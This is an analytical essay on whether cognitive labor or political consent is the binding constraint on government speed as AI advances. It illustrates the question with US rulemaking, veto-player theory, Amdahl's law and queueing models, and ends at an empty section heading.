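# Whether cognitive labor is the binding constraint on how fast governments can act

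## What the question asks and how a government decision is made

A government that wants to ban a chemical, change a tax or join a treaty needs cognitive labor and consent. Cognitive labor is the work of research, analysis, forecasting, drafting, reading public submissions, checking and advising. Consent is approval from those whose approval the decision needs, by law or in practice. Artificial intelligence is greatly reducing the human effort that much of this labor takes. Whether governments will act much faster as a result depends on how much a shortage of cognitive labor was slowing them down.

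Forecasts about technology have made the question pressing. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) forecast that AI able to stand in for human researchers would compress a century of technical progress into a decade, while people and institutions would not speed up to match. Because accelerating technology alone is like slowing down everything else, they compare this to the technical change of 1925 to 2025 happening to people who are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They think AI advisers might help a good deal, but that the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions would still hold decisions back. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) worries that the US federal government is adopting AI more slowly than private firms and so could fall behind even where AI would have helped it.

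An apartment building with a failing boiler has the same problem on a small scale. One owner spends six hours comparing quotes and writing a recommendation. The owners' association meets every three months, and at the first meeting two owners refuse to pay, so the association postpones the vote to the next one. The new boiler starts up seven months after somebody first complained of cold water. Those seven months are the elapsed time, which runs from the start of an action until it takes effect. Working time is the part of it in which someone is working on the matter, here the six hours, the meetings and two days of plumbing. Software that compared the quotes and wrote the recommendation in a minute would save about six hours out of seven months. A binding constraint is the limit that would speed up the whole process if it were loosened, while loosening the others would change little. In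 this building, it is the owners' vote.

In the building next door, all the owners agree and can vote by text message, but the only one who understands boilers has a backlog of other jobs, so the quotes go unread for months. Cognitive labor is the binding constraint there, even though the work itself takes just as little time. Knowing that a decision involved a long wait and little work is therefore not enough to tell what caused the delay.

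### One regulation, from problem to effect

Congress passes statutes, and federal agencies supply much of the detail of US law by writing binding regulations, a process called rulemaking. Suppose that one type of truck brake keeps failing on long descents, and that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes vehicle safety standards, eventually requires a better one. The labels in the right-hand column are rough.

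| Stage | What happens | What fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | Staff connect scattered crashes with one brake design, and managers take the issue up | Mixed: thinking and agreement |
| Analysis | Engineers, economists and lawyers compare the options | Mostly thinking |
| Drafting | Staff write the rule and the case for it | Mostly thinking |
| Clearance inside the agency | Managers and political appointees approve the draft | Mostly agreement, with some checking |
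| OIRA review | A White House office and other agencies go over the draft | Mixed: thinking and agreement |
| Public comment | Outsiders respond, and staff read and answer them | Mixed: a fixed legal wait, then thinking |
| Final rule | Staff revise the draft, and the reviewers see it again | Mixed: thinking and agreement |
| Waiting period | The rule is public but not yet in force | Fixed legal wait |
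| Lawsuit | Opponents ask a court to strike the rule down | Mixed: legal argument and a judge's ruling |
| Implementation | Factories retool and mechanics fit new brakes | Mostly physical work |

Work on the brake rule begins before the rulemaking officially starts. *The Reg Map* (2020), a chart of the process by the consulting firm ICF, lists accident patterns, petitions, court decisions and new statutes among the events that can prompt a rule. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a study by Congress's audit office, GAO, officials described an early phase of indefinite length in which staff gather information and may write a concept document for their managers. The rulemaking generally starts only after management approves that document. Counting from the official start therefore leaves out the time it took to notice the problem and get senior officials to take it seriously.

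Analysis requires physical testing and agreement as well as thinking. If a rule would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, the agency has to weigh the costs and benefits of the alternatives, in money where it can. Other laws require it to study the effects on small businesses and the paperwork the rule would impose. Officials told GAO that these two long-standing duties took more resources than the analytical requirements the White House had added since 2003. For a brake rule, someone also has to test a brake on a real hill. If NHTSA wants to survey ten or more trucking firms about their brakes, it first needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office.

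The resulting draft contains the text of the regulation and a preamble giving the legal authority, the evidence and the reasons. At the Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, managers inside the agency review the draft before the Secretary's office does. The Environmental Protection Agency counts 14 milestones between starting a nonroutine rule and publishing the proposal. Some reviewers look for mistakes, while others decide whether they want the rule at all and can delay a flawless draft as long as a bad one.

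A significant draft rule goes next to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) for review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), OIRA examines the quality of the cost-benefit analysis, checks whether the rule fits the president's policy preferences, and gathers the views of other agencies. The review therefore combines cognitive labor, such as checking the arithmetic, with finding out whether the White House consents to the rule. OIRA generally has 90 days, which can be extended. Independent commissions such as the Securities and Exchange Commission used to be exempt, but a 2025 presidential order requires them to submit their significant rules too.

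GAO examined 12 rules that had been through this review and found that 10 had changed during it. In a Food and Drug Administration rule on dietary supplements, for example, the period for which companies had to keep reserve samples fell from three years to two. The change may have come from a better estimate or from a bargain between two offices. Outsiders often cannot tell, because agencies did not consistently record who had asked for a change.

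NHTSA can now publish its proposal. The law requires it to take public comments and answer the significant ones, a procedure called notice and comment. Agencies typically allow at least 30 days for comments, and the executive order behind OIRA review recommends 60. Faster reading does not shorten this window, which gives truckers, brake makers and the families of crash victims time to find out about the rule and respond. The window is also meant to give the decision legitimacy, so that even people who dislike it accept that it was rightfully made. The hope is that a trucking company that opposed the rule will still fit the brakes because it had a chance to make its case.

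After the comment period closes, the work is mostly reading and writing. Courts expect agencies to respond to every significant issue in the comments, which *The Reg Map* defines as a relevant point that, if adopted, would require a change to the proposal. The final rule must also be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposed one, so if the comments persuade NHTSA to do something quite different, it may have to publish a new proposal and take comments again. The draft final rule then goes back to the managers and to OIRA.

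Most rules cannot take effect until 30 days after publication, and major ones must generally wait at least 60. Congress can use a fast-track procedure to overturn the rule. Anyone the rule harms can usually sue, and a court can cancel it if, among other grounds, NHTSA went beyond its legal authority, skipped a required step or acted arbitrarily. Lawyers on both sides write a great deal for such a case, but the court sets the hearing date and the judges decide. If an agency saved a month by dismissing an awkward comment without proper consideration, the court may cancel the rule and the agency may have to start over.

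Even a rule that survives does not make trucks safer on its effective date. NHTSA can set a later compliance date, which gives manufacturers time to retool and fleets time to replace parts.

An agency with "good cause", such as imminent harm to people, can skip the proposal and the comment period. An agency can also save time on uncontroversial matters by issuing a direct final rule, but if someone opposes the rule, the agency must withdraw it and go through the longer procedure. Repealing a rule generally takes the same steps as making one.

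### Statutes and treaties

The law requires less analysis for a federal statute than for a regulation, but more agreement. Drafting the bill and estimating its cost are mostly cognitive labor. After that, the process is mainly about reaching agreement, although staff keep redrafting as members bargain, so the two are hard to separate. A committee has to take the bill up, the House and the Senate have to pass the same text, and the president has to sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. In the Senate, 41 members can usually keep a bill from reaching a vote. The fixed waits are short. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or send it back. Some statutes take effect when signed, but many leave the details to an agency, which must then go through the same sequence as the brake rule before any physical work begins.

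The House, the Senate and the president are veto players, which Tsebelis (1995) defined in *Decision Making in Political Systems* as individual or collective actors who must agree before the status quo can change. Constitutions create some veto players, but others emerge through politics. For example, Gehlbach notes in *Veto Players* that a party typically gains a veto over policy when it joins a governing coalition, even though no constitution grants it one. Courts are hard to classify because they can strike down a rule, but an agency does not need their permission to issue it.

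A policy can stall even when nobody opposes it. A committee chair may have no objection to a bill but never schedule a hearing, because holding one would take time and annoy a donor. Such a bill lacks political will, which is the commitment of enough decision-makers to adopt a policy despite the drawbacks of doing so.

The number of veto players in a treaty grows with the number of countries. Experts can prepare positions and model the effects of a clause, but countries bargain over the wording itself, so drafting mixes thinking with agreement from the start. Signing ends the negotiation but usually does not yet bind anyone. Each country then ratifies the treaty by its own procedure, which is mostly a matter of agreement. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Many treaties enter into force only after a set number of countries have ratified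 them and a further fixed period has passed. Some governments must then pass a statute or write regulations to carry out what they promised. Physical work, such as dismantling missiles or closing power plants, comes last.

### Three meanings of "act"

A government can be said to have acted when it decides, when its decision becomes binding, or when something changes in practice. For the brake rule, the decision comes when the Secretary of Transportation settles on a standard. The rule becomes binding on its effective date, and the practical change comes when most trucks on the road have the new brakes. For an arms treaty, the three points are signature, entry into force and the scrapping of the last missile. Elapsed time, as defined above, runs until the measure takes legal effect, so it includes the lawsuit only if a court delays that date, and it excludes most of the retooling.

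Each of these can have its own binding constraint. If NHTSA's engineers cannot tell whether the brakes fail from heat or from wear, better analysis alone might speed up the decision. It would do less for the effective date, which also depends on OIRA, the comment window and perhaps a judge. Once the rule is in force, the number of mechanics may limit how fast the brakes are fixed. AI could therefore make a government decide much faster but barely change the date of the first safe descent. The opposite can also happen when the politics was settled long ago and only a backlog of technical work keeps a law from operating.

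Results also depend on state capacity, a government's ability to achieve the policy goals it has set, and good analysis is only part of that capacity. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a field evaluation of a fraud-detection system in a tax department. The software correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspections confirmed that the firms did not exist. No veto player blocked action, but the department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings.

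### Politics and administration

The contrast between thinking and agreeing resembles an older one between politics (who decides, and what) and administration (how officials carry the decision out). *The Study of Administration* (1887), by Woodrow Wilson, then a political scientist and later president, is the best-known American statement of the older contrast. Wilson complained that earlier writers had asked only who should make law and what the law should be, and had left to clerks the question of how to administer it "with enlightenment, with equity, with speed, and without friction". He wanted a technically trained civil service to take that question seriously.

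Wilson did not expect expertise to speed up politics, however. He wrote that where public opinion rules, "practical reform must be slow", because a reformer must persuade citizens first to want some change and then to want this particular one. Even if perfectly instructed minds could reduce political wisdom to a few infallible maxims, he doubted that the country would act on them.

Politics and administration do not separate neatly, so AI cannot simply speed up administration and leave politics alone. Frank Goodnow, who founded the study of administrative law in the United States, defined politics in 1900 as the expression of the state's will and administration as the execution of that will. Overeem (2010) explains in *The politics-administration dichotomy* that Goodnow was describing functions of government, and that he held a single body can perform both. NHTSA is an administrative agency,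 yet when it chooses a stopping distance, and with it how much truck owners should pay to prevent how many deaths, it is helping to decide the state's will. Staff can calculate the costs and the deaths, but truck owners, Congress or the White House may still reject the trade. In a 1987 ruling that the Congressional Research Service quotes, a federal appeals court held that an agency writing such rules "stands in the place of Congress and makes law".

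## The arguments on each side

### The case that governments can speed up

The argument that governments could speed up along with technology has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The supply of AI cognitive labor is growing far faster than the supply of human cognitive labor.
2. Much of what governments do is cognitive labor.
3. The AI systems that speed up research can also advise officials, draft laws, forecast the effects of policies and negotiate.
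4. Governments can therefore speed up too.

No single writer states the whole argument this baldly, but each step has defenders. The figures for AI's growth come from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), in which MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these give 25 times as much AI work each year. That is an increase of 2,400 percent, 600 times the roughly 4 percent annual growth in human research effort, hence their headline claim that AI labor is growing more than 500 times faster than human labor. The ratio compares growth rates, not amounts, so AI's faster growth adds little to total output until AI does about as much of the work as people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would likely reach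 that point in research within two decades, and possibly well within one.

Those figures are about research, but Vaintrob argues that a significant fraction of government work is of a kind that companies have already automated or improved with AI. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has developed detailed scenarios for a world with very capable AI, goes further in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. He counts the work of politicians, bureaucrats and even voters as cognitive tasks, the kind where he expects AI to make the most difference.

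The case extends beyond paperwork to lawmaking and negotiation. Vaintrob imagines legislative tools that pool information from many interested parties, look for possible compromises and check whether a bill conflicts with existing statutes. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could negotiate between countries, which may miss a deal that would suit both because finding it would mean revealing a weakness. AI delegates could share such secrets with each other, report only the agreed terms and erase the rest.

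Shulman's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic. In this example, AI advisers often change what officials want to do, as well as how fast they can do it. A local official in Wuhan who was afraid of raising the alarm could have pointed to an adviser that the leadership trusted. An American president could have learned early that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was damaging the president's chances of reelection by botching its own test and preventing others from testing. European governments that haggled over vaccine prices could have seen that they were losing $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. Shulman thinks that credible information would have prevented much of the trouble, even though these all look like failures of nerve or judgment.

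His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that politics is about power. He said an opposition party might ask its own AI how to delay the vaccine until after the election. Shulman replied that such sabotage works because voters blame the wrong people, and that if even 5 percent of them took good advice about who was responsible, politicians would have much less reason to try it. He added that leaders already in office could get a lot done without persuading everyone else.

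That seems right for anything a leader can order. It is less convincing for everything else, since voters can punish sabotage only at the next election. Shulman suggests that countries might hold elections more often if technology sped up tenfold or more, but he admits that such changes face great inertia. Wiblin pointed out that in the United States, more frequent elections would probably take a constitutional amendment. People also have to trust the adviser. Shulman gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, the company that makes it, and gets an answer that favors OpenAI.

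Governments could also act faster by asking for consent less often. *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), a white paper on AI agents in public administration, proposes that legislators set broad goals and that agents then adjust the specific rules and thresholds with little or no human involvement. A city might tell its agent to get particulate pollution below the level that harms health, at the lowest total cost, and the agent would work out the details with agents acting for private companies. Congress already delegates a great deal to agencies such as NHTSA, but NHTSA needs a new rulemaking to change a required stopping distance. Under this proposal, an agent could change it every month.

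This is probably the best argument for a large speed-up, because it does not depend on people agreeing faster. They would still have to agree on the goal and keep accepting rules that nobody voted on. Ilves and colleagues leave open what kind of oversight would keep such rules legitimate. They also ask why their proposal should succeed when earlier attempts to write law as computer code have struggled.

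### Some things speed up more than others

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept most of the premises but expect the acceleration to be uneven. One way to picture this is their comparison with people who are awake for 100 minutes a day. Another is to replay history at ten times the speed, so that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led them to take a quite different and much riskier course. Thinking is the constraint in that replay, but it is the thinking of a few particular people, and a thousand more analysts would not have given the president more time.

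Institutions also cause delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and that even superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, might not shorten this dramatically. Terms of office last for years, and the people in charge need time to learn about the issues they are deciding. Officials could already get better advice from impartial experts, but they choose advisers largely for loyalty, personal acquaintance and shared ideology. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not measure how common this is. If it is common, more good advice will help less than the case for speed-up suggests, because officials are not using the advice they can already get.

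Some of these delays are less fixed than they look, and may persist only because nobody has wanted badly enough to change the schedule. A legislature that meets twice a year can usually call a special session if its members want one, just as the owners in the apartment building could have met before the next quarter.

They want governments to start early because of this uneven pace. They argue that governments should act now rather than wait for later AI, which will be much better at solving problems, because some opportunities will have gone by then. The United States and China, for example, might agree now that whichever of them first builds superintelligence will share the benefits, because each would rather be sure of 20 percent than have a 20 percent chance of everything. Once one country has built it, that country no longer has this reason to agree, and better analysis will not change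 that. They also recommend lifting the restrictions that keep civil servants from using the best models, and agreeing in advance on what will count as the start of the explosion, such as AI doing half the labor of machine learning research. These measures let slow procedures start earlier, so that the slow part is over before the decision becomes urgent, but they do not make the procedures faster.

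### AI can write a law but not pass it

Jennifer Pahlka, who helped set up the US Digital Service, a White House technology team, wants governments to use far more AI. She has also put the reply most directly. In ChinaTalk's *State Capacity for the AI Era*, a 2026 podcast interview, she said New Jersey's unemployment insurance operates under 7,119 pages of active regulations. She considers a program with that many rules impossible to administer, especially in a crisis, when claims can rise to 10 or 20 times normal. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, estimated that people would need tens of thousands of hours to map and simplify the rules, whereas AI could get 95 percent of the way there.

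Pahlka agreed that the tools now exist. She said AI can rewrite the law, "but it cannot get that law passed". She sees the political system as the binding constraint.

One reason bad rules persist is that some people benefit from them. Pahlka used to believe that a pointless requirement would disappear once somebody showed that it was pointless. She changed her mind over fifteen years of work on government reform, because she kept finding people whose business depended on the dysfunction. Some obstacles are also deliberate. She thinks politicians designed the work requirements in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, to make the system work badly. Schneider guessed that a reformer could fix about 80 percent of the problems before running into real ideological disputes. Pahlka said he might be right, but that interest groups would resist some of those fixes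 too.

Another reason concerns the proposal to let legislators set goals and let agents do the rest. Pahlka, who endorsed *The Agentic State*, would like a similar arrangement with agencies in place of agents. But she says legislators often write detailed rules precisely because they disagree on the goal. One thinks a program exists to keep people out of the emergency room and another thinks it exists to keep costs down, yet both can vote for the same eligibility form. An agent that has to pursue both aims needs a figure for how much the state should pay to prevent one emergency visit. The two legislators avoided setting that figure in order to pass the bill. If they had to set it first, the bill could lose its majority.

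Consent is also a problem inside agencies. Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, gives the example of a federal information security law that lets software teams choose the measures that suit their project from a menu of about 300. In practice, teams often have to carry out all 300, which adds months and sometimes years. Several layers of managers have to approve even a simple website, and most of them cannot judge which measures matter. Compliance officers have good reason to refuse anything less than the full list, since they would share the blame for a breach. A single refusal is enough to stop a team from taking the less cautious option. Pahlka calls this a cascade of rigidity because the law loses some of its flexibility at every step down the hierarchy.

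Pahlka's example also partly supports the other side. If AI could carry out and document all 300 measures in a day, most of the delay would disappear even if managers remained just as afraid of blame. That fear would still be the underlying cause, but labor would have been the scarce resource. Pahlka worries, however, that AI tools will have to pass through the same cascade before anyone in government can use them. One official who had heard that AI was risky told health researchers that certain programs could not use "algorithms", which would have ruled out ordinary statistics. Somebody eventually corrected the mistake.

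In 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. For example, more pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes this passage and agrees with much of Amodei's essay, but finds human imperfections and institutional and legal constraints more binding than he does. The economist Jones opens a paper on AI with the same passage, and other economists have built formal models around the same idea. The idea does not settle what is scarce in government. For the truck brake rule it might be White House approval, but it might equally be a test track or a hearing date.

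A more historical version comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their joint work, Narayanan expects the transformative effects of AI to unfold over decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* lays out the steps they have in mind: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt the products, and finally, in diffusion, processes, organizations, laws and norms change to make good use of them. A government has to act to make these last changes before AI can speed it up. A benefits office can buy an AI system in the spring, but if the law says that a human official must decide each claim, the system can't decide any until the legislature changes the law.

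This claim is about institutions, so rapid progress in AI does not refute it. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate the impact of AI, but still grants that organizations and institutions hold back its spread, especially where safety is at stake. The weakness is that Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from earlier technologies such as electric motors, which could not advise factory owners on how to rearrange their factories.

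Wiblin and Shulman emphasize this difference in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an earlier part of the same conversation. Wiblin argues that once AI is better than people at management, a company can let an AI work out how the company should use AI, and slow human learning no longer matters much. Shulman adds that a legal requirement for human decisions would not help for long, because the human would become a rubber stamp, much as politicians already sign memos that their subordinates wrote.

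Rubber-stamping explains how one busy official could approve more decisions, but not how a bill gets past a senator who opposes it. And if legislators did start to approve whatever their AI advisers sent them, they would lose time to reflect and also some of what makes their work worthwhile. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) argue that setting the agenda, forming a common will and making the final choice are core democratic functions, which people cannot outsource without undermining their value.

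How serious a drawback this is depends on whether legitimacy comes from procedures or from competence, a question Narayanan raises in his talk. People generally accept interest rates that a central bank sets in an afternoon without a parliamentary vote. If good results would lead them to accept pollution limits set the same way, governments could drop many procedures. People might not accept taxes set that way, however good the results.

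### Is thinking the slow part?

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if thinking, or waiting for somebody to do the thinking, takes up most of the elapsed time. If most of that time goes to comment periods, court dates and winning over the White House, AI could do a thousand times as much analysis and the rule would take effect only a little sooner.

The premise that government work is cognitive also covers two kinds of task. Some tasks, such as estimating how many crashes a new brake would prevent, can be done by anyone with the skill, while others have to be done by a particular person. A senator's vote on a bill counts because the senator cast it, so even a perfect AI prediction of that vote would not count as a vote. Shulman is right that politicians and voters spend their time thinking, but it does not follow that someone else's thinking can replace theirs.

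Easier analysis also helps people who want to stop a rule. Vaintrob mentions AI-assisted lobbying as a way for companies to gain political power. A trucking association that once sent NHTSA a ten-page objection can now send a thousand pages with a study attached, and the agency has to answer every significant point.

The best response to all this is Shulman's argument that thinking can produce agreement. Suppose two senators both want fewer deaths on long descents but disagree about whether heat or wear makes the brakes fail. A good enough test would settle the question, and the bill could move forward. Now suppose that one of them knows exactly what the brakes would do and represents a state full of small trucking firms that cannot afford them. More analysis might find a cheaper brake or a fair way to compensate the firms. It might also confirm that the senator was right to object. Much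 of the dispute between the two sides is about how often opponents of a policy have the facts wrong and how often they understand it and would lose by it.

### Making political will testable

A lack of "political will" can explain any delay after the fact if the only evidence of will is whether the bill passed. Used this way, the term just labels whatever other explanations leave unexplained, and the claim that governments lack will more than they lack analysis can never be proved wrong.

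To test whether political will was missing, someone has to pin down each part of its definition before the outcome is known:

- **Enough decision-makers** has to mean particular people whose approval the procedure requires. For a New Jersey statute, that is normally the governor and a majority in each chamber.
- **A policy** has to mean a specific text, because almost everyone is in favor of simpler rules in general.
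- **The drawbacks** have to include a definite cost, such as angering the contractor that maintains the old computer system.
- **Commitment** has to show in something that costs the person effort or favor, such as sponsoring the bill or giving it scarce hearing time. A speech about red tape is not enough.

With these in place, the claim can be proved false. Suppose the governor and both majorities have committed themselves to a simpler unemployment program, and the bill still sits for a year while staff work out which of the 7,119 pages contradict each other. Political will is then not the binding constraint. But if the majority refuses a finished text because of the contractor, will is the constraint, and better drafting would not have helped. A less clear-cut case is that legislators might have no view until somebody shows them a 200-page version, and then back it. Will was missing in that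 case because nobody had done the analysis.

Pahlka came close to making this point in her ChinaTalk interview, where she conceded that reformers have not really tested political will because nobody has been able to tell legislators what to aim for. She said only that the rules of a simpler program would need more than 20 pages and far fewer than 7,000. This concession weakens her example, because New Jersey's rules cannot show that politics blocks a simpler program if no one has yet put one in front of the politicians. Until recently, writing one would have taken those tens of thousands of hours. With AI, it takes little work to write one and see how politicians respond.

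### What each side predicts

The two arguments lead to different expectations about things that researchers can observe.

| Evidence | If cognitive labor is the binding constraint | If consent is the binding constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Records of delay | Files mostly wait for someone to analyze, draft or check them | Finished drafts wait for approval, or go back for changes that satisfy an opponent |
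| Agency staffing | Agencies that gain skilled staff act much sooner, and those that lose them slow down | Staffing changes the quality of the work more than the date of the decision |
| Very fast action | Governments move fast when the analysis is ready or when they bring in many more people to do it | Governments move fast when opposition collapses, even if the analysis is thin |
| AI already in use | The whole process gets shorter | Drafting gets shorter, and the final date hardly moves |
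| Experiments on agreement | Better information and AI mediation bring opponents to a deal they keep | People understand each other better but still vote as before |

MacAskill and Moorhouse's view implies that routine decisions nobody opposes should speed up a great deal, while treaties and constitutional changes should speed up much less. The gap between the fastest and slowest things governments do should therefore widen, but an average across all government decisions could hide this completely.

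Some of the evidence can support either side. A draft may sit on a manager's desk for a long time because the manager objects to it, or because the manager has 40 other drafts to read. Emergencies are even harder to interpret because they tend to silence opponents and bring in extra staff at the same time.

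## Models of bottlenecks and what they predict

If AI made all the thinking behind a regulation ten times as fast, the regulation would not take effect ten times as soon. Computer engineers know the reason as Amdahl's law. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued that machines with many processors would gain less than their promoters hoped, because some of the work has to happen in sequence however many processors there are. The formula that now carries Amdahl's name covers any process in which one part speeds up and the rest does not:

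overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of elapsed time spent on the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that work gets. A hypothetical rule takes 48 months, 24 for thinking and 24 for approvals, comment periods and other waits, so p is 0.5. If thinking were ten times as fast, it would take 2.4 months and the rule would take 26.4, an overall speed-up of 1.8 times. If thinking took no time, the rule would still take 24 months.

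| Thinking time in a 48-month rule | Total if thinking is twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (p = 0.25) | 42 months | 37.2 months | 36 months |
| 24 months (p = 0.5) | 36 months | 26.4 months | 24 months |
| 43.2 months (p = 0.9) | 26.4 months | 9.1 months | 4.8 months |

Most of the gain comes early. For the rule that is half thinking, doubling the pace of thinking saves 12 months, and raising it to ten times the original pace saves another 9.6. Further progress in AI can save at most 2.4 months more. The share of thinking also matters a great deal. If AI doubles the pace of thinking, a rule that is 90 percent thinking takes 26.4 months, the same as the half-thinking rule takes at ten times the pace.

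A government that wanted to keep up with a century of technical progress in a decade would need to act about ten times as fast. Even if thinking took no time, p would have to be at least 0.9, because everything else has to fit into a tenth of the original time. The 48-month rule would have to be finished in 4.8 months. A 60-day comment window and the 60-day wait before a major rule takes effect use up four of those months, which leaves a little over three weeks for all the approvals, including OIRA's review, for which it generally has 90 days.

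The value of p is easy to get wrong because it is a share of elapsed time, which timesheets do not measure. If more labor would remove the wait, p includes the months a file waits for an analyst to become free, but not the months it waits for a senator to change sides.

The formula also treats the other 24 months and the amount of analysis the rule needs as fixed. Computer scientists have long objected that people tend to run larger problems on faster machines. Likewise, an agency that could do analysis ten times faster might do ten times as much and still publish the rule after 48 months. If judges came to expect the longer analysis, the agency would have little choice but to provide it.

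### Steps that overlap or repeat

Amdahl's law is simplest to apply when steps follow one another, but NHTSA's economists can estimate costs while its engineers test brakes. Project planners therefore look for the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before it. Only time saved on that chain brings the end date forward.

Suppose the hill test takes eight months and the cost estimate five, and drafting cannot start until both are ready. Software that produced the estimate in a day would save no time. A second test track that cut the test to four months would save only three months, because drafting would then wait for the estimate. With both the track and the software, the agency would save four months. AI can therefore make fixing other delays more worthwhile, even where it saves no time by itself.

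Overlaps also reduce the maximum speedup for the 48-month rule. If six of its 24 months of thinking ran alongside longer waits, instant thinking would cut the total only to 30 months.

Cheap cognitive labor can also let an agency do steps in parallel that it would otherwise do in sequence. An agency could draft three versions of a rule while its managers were still debating which one they wanted, and have the chosen version ready the morning after they decided. With human staff, it would have to pay people to write two drafts that it would discard. Some steps must still happen in order. NHTSA, for example, cannot respond to public comments before it receives them.

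In the simplest critical path, every step happens once, but drafts often go back for changes. Suppose each round of White House review takes six months and reviewers return half the drafts each time. A draft then needs two rounds on average, or 12 months. If AI caught enough mistakes that reviewers returned only one draft in five, the average would fall to 1.25 rounds, or seven and a half months. Poor analysis would therefore have caused four and a half months of delay that looked like waiting for approval. But if reviewers return drafts because they dislike the policy, correcting mistakes will not reduce the share they return.

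### Why a little extra capacity can clear a backlog

Files also wait for their turn. The simplest model of a queue has one desk, where cases arrive at random, take varying amounts of work and go through in order. As long as the desk can handle more cases than arrive, the average time a case spends there, including both the wait and the work, is

W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

An office that receives nine applications a month and can handle ten takes an average of one month to finish each one. Staff work on the application for about three days of that month, and it waits in a queue for the rest.

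Raising capacity from 10 to 20 cuts the average time to 0.09 months, or less than three days. This saves far more than the day and a half taken off the three days of work. Even raising capacity from 10 to 11 would halve the average time. A nearly full office has so little slack that one busy week can leave a backlog for months, and a small increase in capacity lets it catch up much sooner. This is a good reason to think that AI could save far more time than the hours of work it replaces.

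The gain lasts until demand catches up. If arrivals rise to 19 a month, the average time returns to one month, although the office now decides more than twice as many cases, which may be well worth having. At 21 arrivals a month, the formula no longer applies because the backlog grows indefinitely, by about one case a month. Demand may well rise, because the people who send applications, petitions and objections can use AI too.

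Speeding up one step can also move the backlog to the next. Suppose a deputy who can review ten draft rules a month receives nine. If easier drafting raised that to 9.9, the average time a draft spent with the deputy would rise from one month to ten. Software that summarized the drafts would help if the deputy lacked time to read them, but not if the deputy was putting off a decision.

Real offices are less orderly than the model. They handle urgent files first, so a backlog of routine permits may not delay a rule the Secretary cares about. Officials can also keep putting off a file they would rather not deal with. The model is of little use for treaties, which don't arrive in a steady stream of similar cases.

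### When no proposal can pass

More capacity does not help if the people who have to agree want incompatible things. Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows or as they move further apart ideologically. Tsebelis built the theory to compare political systems that look very different, such as the United States, which has a president, two chambers and two weak parties, and Denmark, which has one chamber and many strong parties.

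The brake standard can be represented as a point on a line. The law now requires trucks to stop within 300 feet. The House would most like 250 feet and the Senate 340, and each chamber prefers whatever is closer to its own ideal. The House will accept anything from 200 to 300 feet, because all of these are at least as close to 250 as the present standard is. The Senate will accept anything from 300 to 380. Both accept only 300 feet, which is already the law, so no change can pass.

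Suppose both chambers know exactly what each truck stopping distance would cost and how many lives it would save, but the House cares more about the lives and the Senate more about the cost. More studies would not change the distance either chamber prefers, and the required distance would stay at 300 feet.

A worse law would be easier to change. If the present standard were 400 feet, both chambers would prefer anything between 280 and 400. The new standard would depend partly on proposal power, which Gehlbach's chapter, also titled *Veto Players*, lists alongside the number of players and their preferences. If the Senate wrote the bill and allowed no amendments, it could get its preferred 340 feet, while the House in the same position could get a standard just above 280.

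The chambers could also disagree about the 300-foot standard for a different reason. Suppose both want the shortest stopping distance that adds no more than $1,000 to the price of a truck. The House's advisers think $1,000 is enough to achieve 250 feet. The Senate's advisers think it is enough to achieve only 340, so that even the present standard costs too much. The chambers therefore want the same distances as before and vote the same way. If a careful trial then shows that $1,000 is enough to achieve 270 feet, and both chambers believe the result, both will want 270 and the bill can pass.

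Analysis settled the deadlock over facts but did nothing to resolve the one over goals, although the voting records would look identical. One way to tell the two kinds of deadlock apart is to ask each side before the trial what result would change its vote.

A model that places policies on a single line leaves out bargains that involve other issues. Even in the deadlock over goals, the House might get 280 feet by offering a subsidy to the truckers the Senate is worried about, and AI could help find a package like that. More information can also prevent a deal. Two chambers might be willing to pass a vague bill until a study shows whose truckers will pay for it.

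Veto player theory is mainly about whether policy can change. Predicting speed from it requires a further assumption, such as that deadlocked players wait for an election to replace one of them. Only records of actual laws can show whether more veto players mean longer delays.

Ganghof (2003) calls the basic idea of veto player theory "plain common sense" and notes how hard it is to distinguish real veto players from actors who are merely influential. A researcher who counted a truckers' association as a veto player only when a bill failed could never prove the theory wrong. Judging political will by the outcome has the same problem.

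### Four tests for a binding constraint

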